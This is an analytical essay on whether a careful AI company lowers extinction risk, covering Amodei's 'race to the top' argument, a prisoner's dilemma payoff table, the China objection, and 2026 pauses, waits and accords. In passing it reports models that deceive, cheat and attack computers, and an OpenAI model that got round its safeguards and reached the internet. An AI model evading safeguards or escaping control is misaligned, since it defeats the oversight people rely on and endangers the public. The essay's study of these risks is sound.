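
### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

Amodei argues that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would be if the company didn't exist. In Part 2 of his essay, he says the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with fixed odds. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, job candidates and customers prefer the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to keep up. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more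 interested in it.

To illustrate the defence with invented numbers, suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 20% if the careful company stays out and 18% if it takes part. Taking part then lowers the chance by two percentage points, which saves an expected 160 million lives in a world of eight billion. But the company's presence may also make everyone hurry. If that raises the chance to 22%, the company has added as much risk as it hoped to remove.

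Anthropic probably both lowers the risk through its safety work and raises it by speeding up the race. If the safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, a faster race cancels that benefit once it raises the risk by a ninth, from 18% back to 20%. To know that it was helping, the company would have to measure both effects fairly precisely, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to compare with this one.

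There is some evidence for each effect. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is what a race to the top should produce. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic draws others into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are woefully inadequate, as he believes, the first race does not justify the second.

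Even if the favourable numbers are right, they justify only the company's decision to take part in the race, not the race itself, because they assume the race will happen anyway. The remaining 18% risk still amounts to 1.44 billion expected deaths. Suppose all developers could stop together and that this would leave a 1% risk. Continuing would then add 17 percentage points of risk, yet the careful company could still truthfully say that its participation lowered the risk by two points.

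Amodei has other reasons to carry on. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely. A pause that included every relevant country and company would remove only the first reason. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support such a pause. If he would, the case for building AI depends on other people refusing to stop. Otherwise, he needs to defend the whole risk without appealing to what less careful companies would do.

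The defence is also weaker when several companies use it, since they cannot all be the most careful. Each may sincerely think its rivals are more reckless, because it knows its own precautions best. Being safer than the alternative is a low standard too, since a company with a terrible safety record could meet it if its competitors were slightly worse.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's responsibility for his own actions, and Newport's reply to the companies is much the same. Someone who agrees with Williams can reject the companies' defence without disputing any of Amodei's claims about rivals.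 For everyone else, the defence depends on whether Anthropic's participation really lowers the risk.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Developers may all prefer a slower race and still fail to get one. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says companies acting alone in their own interest may produce the worst outcome for everyone.

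In this invented example, two companies compete in a market worth 100 if humanity survives. They split it equally if both race or both slow down, while a company that races alone takes 90. The extinction risk is 2% if both slow down, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. The table shows the first company's expected value, which is its share multiplied by the chance of survival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
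|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 49 | 9 |
| **Company races** | 81 | 40 |

Racing gives a company the higher expected value in both columns, so both companies race and expect 40 each. If neither raced, they could expect 49 each, with a tenth of the risk.

The companies in this example care only about money. If their executives also valued human survival at more than four times the whole market, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would disappear. Executives who believe their own warnings presumably value survival at least that highly. But they might still race if they thought slowing down would barely reduce the risk. If slowing down alone only lowered the risk from 20% to 19.5%, because many other companies carried on, they would have to value survival at about 64 times the market for slowing down to be the better choice.

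This creates a difficulty for Amodei, whose case for taking part assumes that rivals follow Anthropic's example. If they do, they might also follow it in slowing down. Some evidence suggests they would, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after he called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours.

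Turning the endorsement into an agreement is harder, because competition law may treat rivals who agree to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's proposal that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He now also wants a law that binds every frontier developer. In the example, a penalty of more than 32 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both columns. Legislators could therefore solve the problem between American companies even if executives continued to act in their own interest.

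### The objection about China

No legislature can fine both the United States and China. Opponents of a slowdown argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them and an authoritarian government will control the world's most powerful technology.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it. This estimate assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. thezvi doubts that they would push the frontier much further by themselves, and both he and Amodei point out that America can slow them by restricting sales of advanced chips. The American government has done so only in part. VOA's *US,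 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it licenses some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

Newport thinks companies shouldn't make the argument, because managing rivalry between countries is the government's job. When American biotechnologists worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, he says, they lobbied Congress and international bodies for limits instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a cloned human would have given China no military advantage.

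Basu wants the United States to seek a global agreement, but he argues that it shouldn't develop AI at full speed even if the attempt fails. The United States used atomic bombs in war when it was the only country that had them, and no country has used them in war since the Soviet Union built its own. He suggests the same may apply to AI. If the worry is that one country will dominate the others, this is a reason to fear a second AI power less than people do. It doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Nuclear deterrence works because governments decide when to launch their weapons, and a second superintelligence that nobody controlled would be an additional danger.

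The two countries' interests differ less than the objection implies, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the citizens of the country that built it. If both governments believed the risk was 10%, each would want the other to slow down and would have good reason to slow down itself. They would still have to detect cheating, and Amodei warns that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement.

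### What developers and governments did in 2026

Most developers say a 10% risk means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up, rather than stopping, so readers can at least check whether developers are going that slowly.

In February, Anthropic weakened its main promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change follows from the belief that a careful company must stay in the race. But it removes the commitment to pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most likely to be careless.

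OpenAI has stopped some work after things went wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman was discussing with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Later that month OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Pausing after an incident works only if the incident is survivable, and OpenAI's own warnings about superintelligence cast doubt on that.

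#### Amodei's two essays

The most detailed plan came from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei linked to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Marks had signed, and adopted its goal. He said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared studying alignment in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

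Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to what its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun it, but thezvi says that both Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

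On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the decision proactive, not a response to any incident. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

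This goes further than the February policy required, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic was giving an advantage to a rival that had not stopped. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day, though a broker began recommending them the same day and they joined an important share index. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down benefits developers financially because each new model costs far more than the last.

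Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the company will not use it to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 but needs to stop the car.

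Amodei said that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the dangerous stage. On that assumption, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would total about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the waits. So the law might give researchers the time Amodei says they need, but Anthropic's voluntary wait will not. Amodei calls the voluntary wait a first small step, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents all the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

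OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove its safeguards for one level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to UA.News, OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control, but it did not specify the government's role or any penalty for a company that broke the limits. Without those, its proposal does not change the prisoner's dilemma.

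#### Governments

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Companies that consider AI an extinction risk thus agreed to regulate themselves, although Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

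The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the November talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* quotes him as wanting no illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they left this out of their written statements. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful when an AI system escapes its developers, but none of these measures limits what either country may build.

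Unlike these developers, Trump has given hardly any warnings about AI. At a summit in Shenzhen he called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle it. A government that believes this has no reason to impose the speed limit Amodei wants, and without that limit Anthropic has only its own 14 days.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI altogether if it concluded that nobody could do so safely. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe AI is possible, or of how the company would discover that it wasn't. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and the company evidently doesn't regard that as a reason to stop.
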